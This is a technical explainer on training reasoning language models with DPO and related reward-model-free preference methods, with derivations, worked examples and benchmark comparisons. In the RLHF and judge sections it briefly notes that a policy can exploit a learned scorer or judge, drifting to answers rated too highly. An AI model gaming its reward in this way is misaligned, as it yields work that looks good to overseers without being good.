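# Preference optimisation without explicit reward models in training reasoning language models

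## Background: how reasoning models are trained, and where reward and value models come in

Preference optimisation without an explicit reward model is a family of methods for training a language model on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. The older approach uses such pairs to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. They tested it on sentiment, summaries and dialogue. Other researchers have since applied it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

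### Answers as probabilities

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Reinforcement learning has a word for a rule that gives each possible action a probability, *policy*, and the literature uses it for the language model under training. The usual symbol is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, $y_1$ to $y_n$, each given everything before it:

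$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a total probability of 0.36, the product of the three. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, here −0.11 − 0.69 − 0.22 = −1.02. For long answers only the sum is practical, because the product becomes tiny. A thousand tokens at 0.95 each have a joint probability of about 5 × 10⁻²³, but a log-probability of about −51. So a long answer is very improbable as a whole even when every token in it is likely, and two correct solutions of different lengths can differ greatly in log-probability without differing in quality.

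Length matters because of the chain of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes before its final answer. In Lambert's *Lecture 5*, part of a course on post-training (all the training that follows the initial training on web text), a reasoning model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 tests the numbers one by one, keeps a running total (2 + 3 = 5, 5 + 5 = 10, and so on up to 77) and then states the result. On harder problems the chain can run to thousands of tokens. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* that a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" in the prompt can lead a model to write out intermediate steps, and that doing so improves its accuracy. The probabilities are calculated in the same way with a chain of thought, because the chain and final answer form one sequence and the sum runs over both.

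The simplest way to teach a model such answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-probability of a collection of good answers. The loss is the negative of the sum above, averaged over the collection, and it covers only the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes an open training recipe whose SFT data comprised 9 million examples, with 27 billion tokens counting towards the loss.

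*RASFT* (2026) states that an expert's solution to a reasoning problem is only one of many possible paths to the answer, yet the SFT loss pushes the model towards each of its tokens equally. SFT also has no way to mark an answer as bad; that requires comparisons.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. They also disagree, so a model of their choices has to be a model of probabilities. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

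$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

If one answer has reward 2.0 and the other 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the first answer wins with probability 0.82. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change this probability, since it depends only on the gap. DPO relies on this property. Two people judging the pair independently would agree about 70% of the time. The labellers OpenAI hired for its InstructGPT models agreed with one another at a similar rate, in 72.6% of cases, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

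### The reward-model pipeline

The same OpenAI paper set out what became the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps.

OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For a further 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers each, and every ranking yielded all the pairs it contained, so nine answers gave 36. On these pairs OpenAI trained the reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Its loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, with $y_w$ the chosen and $y_l$ the rejected answer. In the example above the loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose the answer with the higher reward and 1.70 if the labeller chose the other, so training moves the scores towards the human ordering. The third step used 31,000 prompts with no human labels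 at all. The policy wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy taken after SFT.

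Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To estimate it, one samples answers from the policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero if the two models agree everywhere, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that were rare under the reference model. For example, if the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", the reference model gives each 0.5, and the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.037 units of reward, so the move raises the objective only if the average score rises by more than that. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

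The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. A policy trained to raise the score can drift to answers that the reward model scores too highly, a failure known as over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Text is made of discrete tokens, so one cannot simply differentiate the score with respect to the policy's weights. OpenAI instead used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples answers and makes their tokens more or less likely depending on how well the answers score. The reward normally arrives only at the end of an answer, so it doesn't show which of several hundred tokens deserve the credit. A separate network, the value model (or critic), helps assign credit by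 predicting the final score from an unfinished answer. If it predicts 0.4 before a reasoning step and 0.7 after it, the step looks good, and PPO raises the probability of its tokens even if a later mistake spoils the result. OpenAI initialised the value model from the reward model's weights, but the two have different roles. The reward model defines what counts as a good answer, while the value model predicts that score partway through and serves only to make learning less noisy.

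The value model is awkward to train. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that it is typically about as large as the policy, and that a score on the last token alone makes it hard to learn accurate predictions at every token. The same paper introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method without a value model. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. As first published, it still used a learned reward model, so a method without a value model can still depend on a reward model.

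### Three meanings of "without a reward model"

The phrase has at least three uses in the literature, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

In the strict sense, training without a reward model uses no learned scorer. DPO and its close variants meet this definition when people label the pairs. The loss takes two answers and a label for which one was preferred, and no network scores the answers beforehand. Rafailov and colleagues described their method as working "without explicit reward modeling or reinforcement learning". The word "explicit" is necessary because, after training, one can still compute an implicit reward for any answer from the policy and the reference model, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". Plain SFT on human demonstrations also has no scorer, though it isn't usually described that way.

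Other authors mean that an automatic checker supplies the score. A program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it may use PPO, GRPO or a related algorithm. In the reasoning stage of *Rufus-Air*, Chang and colleagues matched mathematical answers with a dedicated tool, ran generated Python programs to check logic puzzles, and compared science answers with reference texts by approximate string matching. Rejection sampling, which samples many answers and fine-tunes on the correct ones, can use the same kind of signal. So can DPO, if correct solutions become the chosen answers and incorrect ones the rejected answers. The checker does not assess the reasoning, so this kind of training reinforces any reasoning trace that ends in a correct answer, as *Native Reasoning Models*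 (2026) observes.

A checker also weakens the case for the KL penalty, because there is no learned reward model whose scores could become unreliable as the policy changes. According to Lambert's lecture, training on single-turn mathematics usually sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero, and *Rufus-Air* did so in its reasoning stage. The penalty has recently begun to return in long agent tasks, where the concern is stability.

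The loosest use of the phrase "without a reward model" covers scores from a language model acting as judge, either a different model or the policy itself. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, uses a separate judge. A language model marks each report from 0 to 4 on every criterion in a list written for that question. The weighted average makes up half of the reward, and GRPO trains the agent on the total. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has the policy judge its own answers on tasks that no program can check. Its developers report that they dispensed with conventional reward models that output a single number, but they also trained the judge by reinforcement learning and call it a "generative reward model". This seems to be training without a reward model only in the sense that the scorer shares its weights with the policy and writes out its reasoning. The phrase fits a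 judge that nobody has trained for the purpose somewhat better, although its verdicts still come from a learned model and the policy can learn to exploit them.

Sources classify the same method differently. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical handbook on reinforcement learning for language models, groups DPO with RLHF as training against a "learned judge". *DeepSeekMath* lists DPO under "Rule", because in that setting the correctness of the final answer decided which solution was chosen. It lists PPO and GRPO under "Model", although their reward model was itself trained on rule-based correctness labels. Each classification fits the data its author had in mind. They conflict because DPO specifies how to train on preference labels but not where the labels come from, which can be people, a checker, a judge or even a conventional reward model. A paper that uses DPO on pairs ranked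 by a reward model therefore still depends on that model, even though it is absent from the training loop.

### Reasoning models in 2026

The common starting point is still supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning, the recipe that DeepSeek-R1 made standard in early 2025. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), DeepSeek chose this order because reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced unstructured answers that mixed languages, and a first round of SFT fixed these problems.

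Since then, the pipeline has changed mostly at its end. Many developers now train a set of specialists, for instance in mathematics, coding and web search, and then merge them by on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, the relevant specialist supplies its own probabilities for each next token of that text, and training reduces the KL divergence between the two. This gives the student a signal at every token without a value model. *DeepSeek-V4* merged more than ten specialists this way, replacing the mixed round of reinforcement learning that ended its predecessor's training. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, and *InfiX-V1* (2026) follows the same sequence of SFT, specialist reinforcement learning and distillation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook updated through November 2026, notes that laboratories are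 far from unanimous about the practice.

*Rufus-Air* uses no specialists of its own and passes one model through eight stages. These are ordered broadly by how easily the policy could game the reward, with checkers for mathematics and code early on and a judge of open-ended quality last. Chang and colleagues' stage-by-stage results give some idea of what each stage contributes. SFT alone brought the model to 90.8% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems then raised its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 68.2% to 73.5%. Its AIME score fell to 88.0%, but this may be noise, since repeated runs of the same model on that AIME differed by 4.6 points. In this pipeline, at least, the model gained most of its ability in competition mathematics before any training with rewards.

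Learned reward models are also still in use. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) lists them alongside automatic verifiers as targets of its reinforcement learning stage. None of these five pipelines has DPO as a separate stage. Pipelines that do use it tend to place it between SFT and reinforcement learning, as in the web agent that Verma describes. Lambert considers DPO far simpler than reinforcement learning but finds that reinforcement learning continues to do better, while conceding that the advantage is hard to quantify.

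## Direct preference optimisation and its variants

DPO has the same KL-penalised objective as the reward-model pipeline. Rafailov and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning by deriving a formula that gives the one optimal policy for each reward function. Rearranging this formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy, so a loss meant for training a reward model can train the policy instead.

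### Deriving the loss

For one prompt $x$, the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, so it can join the reward inside a single average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the two terms then merge into one:

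$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. If the denominators of all possible answers added up to 1, they would form a probability distribution and the whole expression would be a KL divergence. They don't, but dividing each of them by their total puts this right. The total is the partition function:

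$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It does not depend on the policy, so bringing it in shifts the objective only by a constant. What remains is a true KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the earlier example, a prompt has two possible answers, "yes" and "no", each with probability 0.5 under the reference model. If "yes" has reward 1 and "no" has reward 0, the best policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.73 when β = 1 and 0.99995 when β = 0.1.

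Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is easy to compute and the second is not. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt have the same $Z(x)$, so the second term cancels. (Answers to different prompts have different partition functions, which is why DPO cannot compare them.) With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^{*}$, the term that remains is the implicit reward:

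$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed preference gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[ \log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) \big) \Big]$$

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the score. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected answers under both the policy and the reference model. The policy generates no text during training. The reference model never changes, so in *Lecture 6* Lambert recommends computing its log-probabilities once and storing them.

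When Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for a dataset, they created a reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen answers. By default, they used a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Lambert recalls in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that other groups took some months to discover that DPO works best with surprisingly low learning rates.

### The gradient and a worked example

The gradient of the loss is

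$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} \Big]$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the last term pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down. The factor in front, a number between 0 and 1, scales each pair's contribution to the update. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is 0.5 for every pair. It rises towards 1 if the rejected answer has a much higher implicit reward than the chosen one, and falls towards 0 if the chosen answer's is much higher, which keeps pairs that the policy already orders correctly from dominating the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this factor could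 make the model degenerate.

The table below follows one pair of solutions to a mathematics problem, with β = 0.1.

| | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (correct) | −40 | −42 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Rejected (incorrect) | −45 | −55 | −10 | −1.0 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is now 0.8. Training has reduced the loss from $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$ to $-\log \sigma(0.8) = 0.371$, and the weighting factor from 0.5 to 0.31. The correct solution has nevertheless become about seven times less likely, since its log-probability fell by 2. The loss still decreased because the incorrect solution's log-probability fell further. The loss would be the same if the correct solution's log-probability had risen by 6 and the incorrect one's had fallen by 2, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes.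 Researchers call such a fall in the correct solution's probability likelihood displacement, and several of the variants below address it in different ways.

### No class of reward functions is lost

Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing the reward as a log-ratio doesn't restrict the preferences that DPO can represent. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions give the same Bradley–Terry probabilities and the same best policy.

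The theorem applies when the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero and β is positive. Every class of equivalent reward functions then contains exactly one of the form $\beta \log \big( \pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \big)$ for some model $\pi$. The proof is to subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward function in the class. The result stays in the class because $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. By the formula for the reward, the result also equals β times the log-ratio for the original reward's best policy.

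The positivity assumption holds for ordinary language models, which give every token a nonzero probability. The theorem guarantees that a suitable distribution exists, but a network of a given size may not be able to represent it, and training on a limited set of pairs may not find it.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and the reward-model pipeline share the same optimum even if real preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model assumed in the derivation, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. That condition easily fails on mathematics tasks.

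### IPO: a bounded target for the margin

A program that checks final answers always ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one, so the preference probability is 1. But $\sigma$ reaches 1 only when the reward gap is infinite, and with an infinite gap the optimal policy gives the incorrect solution zero probability, whatever the value of β. In this limit, β no longer serves its purpose of keeping the policy close to the reference model. Human labels can have the same effect, because a dataset with a single vote for an answer records a 100% preference even if only 80% of people would prefer it.

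Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suspect that RLHF with a separate reward model overfits less than DPO because reward models underfit in practice, which keeps their scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this accidental protection, though stopping training early helps.

They traced the problem to the quantity being maximised. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both DPO and the reward-model pipeline in effect maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison, $\log \big( q/(1-q) \big)$, where $q$ is the probability of winning. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising $q$ from 0.99 to 0.999 is worth as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises $q$ itself, which cannot exceed 1. Its loss is a squared error:

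$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^{2} \right]$$

The constant $\tau$ has the same function as β. In the worked example, the gap between the two log-ratios is −2 − (−10) = 8, and with $\tau$ = 0.1 the target is 5. The IPO loss falls from 25 at a gap of 0 to zero at a gap of 5, then rises to 9 at a gap of 8. The next IPO update would therefore narrow the gap, while DPO would continue to widen it.

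Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with two to four possible answers. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the first is always preferred, DPO ends with all the probability on the first answer for every $\tau$. IPO gives it 0.62 at $\tau$ = 1 and 0.993 at $\tau$ = 0.1. In a three-answer test, DPO also reduced an answer's probability to zero when the data contained no comparison involving it. The same could happen to good solutions missing from the training data, since any dataset contains only a tiny share of the possible solutions to a problem.

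IPO measures the gap between the correct and incorrect solutions relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can therefore reach IPO's fixed target and still favour the incorrect solution. For example, if the reference model gives the incorrect solution a log-probability 8 higher than the correct one and the target is 5, a policy with zero loss still favours the incorrect solution by 3.

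### KTO: labels on single answers

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) replaces pairs with single answers, each labelled good or bad. Its name refers to prospect theory, the psychologists' account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. *MR-Align* (2025), which applies KTO to the factual accuracy of reasoning models, writes the loss as the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $v$ is the value of an answer:

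$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_w\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - z\big) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_l\, \sigma\big(z - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\big) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z$ is β times the policy's average KL divergence from the reference model. The weight $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_w$ for good examples and $\lambda_l$ for bad ones, and these values can be set to compensate for a shortage of either kind.

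Suppose both weights are 1 and $z$ has reached 0.3 in the worked example. The correct solution, with an implicit reward of −0.2, has a loss of 0.62, up from 0.50 at the start. The incorrect one has a loss of 0.21, down from 0.50. KTO's loss therefore discourages lowering the correct solution's implicit reward but doesn't rule it out, because the total still drops from 1.00 to 0.84.

KTO also differs from DPO in how it weights badly misjudged answers. DPO gives the most weight to pairs in the wrong order. In KTO, an answer far from the reference point adds little to the gradient, even if it lies on the wrong side, because the logistic function flattens at both ends. KTO should therefore be less sensitive to wrong labels, such as a "good" label on a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning, but the model may also learn little from hard problems.

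Single labels suit mathematics well. If a model solves a problem in all of eight attempts, or in none of them, DPO cannot use the attempts because they contain no pair of a correct and an incorrect solution. KTO can still use all eight. *KTO* (2024), which introduced the method, reports results that match or exceed those of methods trained on pairs, but concludes that no single loss is best in every setting.

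### ORPO: preference training joined to fine-tuning

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does without a reference model and combines SFT and preference training in one stage. It starts from the average log-probability per token, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\left( \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right)$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The loss, in the form that *RainbowPO* (2024) gives, is

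$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[ \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \lambda \log \sigma\left( \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1 - p_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1 - p_\theta(y_l \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen answer. The second compares the odds of the two answers, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. *ORPO* (2024) argues that odds suit the method better than plain probabilities because there is no earlier SFT stage. A ratio of probabilities would push down the tokens of rejected answers too hard in a model that has not yet adapted to the task, while a ratio of odds pushes them down more mildly.

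If both solutions in the worked example are 100 tokens long, the correct one's average log-probability goes from −0.40 to −0.42 and the incorrect one's from −0.45 to −0.55. The SFT loss rises by 0.02 and the odds-ratio loss falls by about 0.09 before it is weighted by $\lambda$. The total loss falls when $\lambda$ = 1, so training would favour the change, but it rises when $\lambda$ = 0.1, so training would discourage it. How far ORPO protects correct solutions therefore depends on the value chosen for $\lambda$.

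### SimPO: the average log-probability as the reward

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also drops the reference model, for a different reason. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, pointed out that DPO trains a ratio between two models, although only one of them writes the answers afterwards. When they trained models with DPO on chat preferences, the chosen answer ended up with the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO uses that average, which is $\log p_\theta$ in the notation of the ORPO loss, and multiplies it by β to get the reward:

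$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[ \log \sigma\Big( \beta \big( \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) - \gamma \Big) \Big]$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin by which the chosen answer should lead. Per-token averages are small, so SimPO needs a much larger β than DPO. Meng and colleagues used β values of 2.0 to 2.5, with $\gamma$ between 0.3 and 1.6. Unlike IPO's loss, SimPO's loss continues to fall after the margin passes its target.

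The loss has no term that keeps the policy close to the starting model. Meng and colleagues relied on a small learning rate and varied data to do this, and measured only a modest KL divergence from the starting model. They concede that the model could, in principle, degenerate while still reaching a low loss.

SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of open-ended chat questions judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Averaging over length mattered most. In one setting, SimPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.5%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. SimPO's rate fell to 16.8% with $\gamma$ set to zero and to 11.9% without the averaging, which also led the model to write long, repetitive answers.

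### Why length matters more in long reasoning

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so two answers can have very different totals just because their lengths differ. At an average of −0.3 per token, chat replies of 200 and 300 tokens have totals of −60 and −90, a gap of 30. For solutions of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, the totals are −600 and −2,400, a gap of 1,800. A loss with neither a reference model nor averaging over tokens would start from this gap, which has nothing to do with which solution is correct.

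DPO's reference model removes this initial gap, because every log-ratio starts at zero, but length still affects the implicit reward margin during training. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.001, in good and bad answers alike. With β = 0.1, the margin between a chosen reply of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 300 grows by 0.01, which is negligible. For a correct solution of 2,000 tokens and an incorrect one of 8,000, it grows by 0.6. This lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.437, although the policy has learned nothing about mathematics. Averaging the log-ratios per token cancels such a uniform drift at any length.

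Length also affects how much each example contributes to an update. The DPO gradient sums over tokens, so an 8,000-token solution contributes forty times as many terms as a 200-token reply. SimPO divides each answer's contribution to the gradient by its length.

The direct evidence comes from chat models, for which Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length. A high value means that the trained model favours long answers. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. Their training sequences stopped at 2,048 tokens, so the argument for length normalisation in long reasoning relies on the arithmetic above. Lambert notes that Liquid AI trained its LFM2 models with a length-normalised form of DPO.

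Averaging log-probabilities over tokens shrinks the margin produced by a single step as solutions get longer. Suppose two solutions are identical except for one step, at which the policy comes to favour the correct version by 30 units of log-probability. With β = 2, the SimPO margin is 0.3 if the solutions are 200 tokens long, but 0.0075 if they are 8,000 tokens long, far below any $\gamma$ in the range that Meng and colleagues used. Training would then keep trying to widen the margin on a pair that the policy already separates clearly. Values of β and $\gamma$ tuned on chat are therefore unlikely to suit long chains of thought.

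### Accuracy in mathematics

The first tests of DPO included summarising Reddit posts but no mathematics. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's, but this is weak evidence of how DPO affects reasoning.

Meng and colleagues provide the widest comparison of the variants under matched conditions. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on general chat preferences and tuned the settings for each method separately. In the table below, "Base" means that they did the SFT themselves on public data. "Instruct" means that they started from the developer's finished chat model, had it write new answers, and sorted those answers with a learned ranking model. The figures are percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

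| | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| IPO | 27.1 | 39.4 | 22.7 | 58.2 |
| KTO | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |

Seventeen of the twenty results are worse than the starting model. SimPO, the best method on chat, lost 5 to 18 points in every setting. IPO barely changed the Mistral models' scores but halved that of Llama 3 Base, which is hard to reconcile with its aim of keeping the trained model near the reference model. KTO gained 10 points in one setting and lost up to 12 in the others. ORPO lost about 4 points in both Instruct settings, although Meng and colleagues describe it as the exception to the general decline.

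They attribute ORPO's better record to its SFT term. Their full results allow a stronger check, because three other losses in the comparison (RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO) also include a term that raises the log-probability of the chosen answer. On Llama 3 Instruct, the four losses with such a term lowered scores by 1 to 4 points, while the five without one lowered them by 10 to 25. The two groups are just as clearly separated on Llama 3 Base, but not on Mistral. RRHF, which has the term, fell to 4.8% on Mistral Base, and all nine methods finished within about 5 points of one another on Mistral Instruct. The SFT term therefore seems to help, but not reliably.

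These figures measure how much mathematical ability a model loses during training for chat. Meng and colleagues list the training data and a mismatch in prompt format among the possible causes of the loss. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) also finds KTO relatively strong on word problems. However, several of its baseline figures for IPO match those of Meng and colleagues to two decimal places, so it probably adds little independent evidence.

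Two comparisons from 2025 test mathematics directly, and their results are less bleak. *BPO* (2025) reports average scores over five competition-level benchmarks. DPO reached 41.0%, IPO 43.1%, and Cal-DPO, a variant designed to counter likelihood displacement, 43.6%. The paper's own method reached 46.7%. IPO's lead over DPO comes mainly from the larger tests, including 4.4 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. Its 3.3-point lead on AIME 2024 amounts to one problem out of 30. Despite its higher average, Cal-DPO scored 15 points lower than DPO on Minerva Math, though it solved three times as many AIME problems.

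*MDPO* (2025) trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct and tested it on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. DPO brought only limited gains, and SimPO did better than DPO on both. On Llama 3 Base after chat training, however, SimPO scored 7 points lower than DPO on GSM8K.

In both of these papers, the newly proposed method performed best. That calls for some caution, since Meng and colleagues found that careful tuning made a large difference to every method and suspected that earlier papers had tuned their baselines too little. Tuning could explain differences of two or three points between loss functions. Lambert goes further and judges that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

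## Turning correct and incorrect solutions into preference pairs

Lambert believes the data matters more than the algorithm, which would make the source of the preference pairs an important choice. For chat, people or a learned ranking model usually supply the preferences. Many reasoning problems come with a known final answer, so a program can supply them instead, without anyone having to read the solutions. The model writes several solutions to a problem, the program checks each final answer, and any correct solution can be paired with any incorrect one.

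### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, set out the procedure that much later work builds on. Earlier attempts to run DPO in repeated rounds had improved general instruction-following but had done little for reasoning. Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. Each round had four steps:

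1. The current model writes 30 solutions to every problem.
2. A program marks a solution as correct if its final answer matches the known one.
3. The program forms 10 pairs per problem by going down the lists of correct and incorrect solutions in parallel, starting a list again when it runs out. After the removal of overlong solutions, 55,000 to 60,000 pairs remain.
4. Training on these pairs produces the model for the next round.

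In each round, the model that wrote the solutions is also the reference model. β therefore limits how far the policy moves within a round, but not how far it drifts from the original model over several rounds. The loss adds a negative log-likelihood term on the correct solution to the DPO loss, and this term proved essential.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each round. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions.

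| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

On GSM8K the gain per round shrank from 17.5 points to 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5, the last being about seven of the 1,319 test problems. Pang and colleagues suspect that reusing the same training problems limits the gains. The model also makes fewer mistakes to learn from as it improves. On ARC the number of pairs fell from 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, because for many questions the model no longer generated any wrong answers. In the later rounds the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, to try to get more incorrect solutions.

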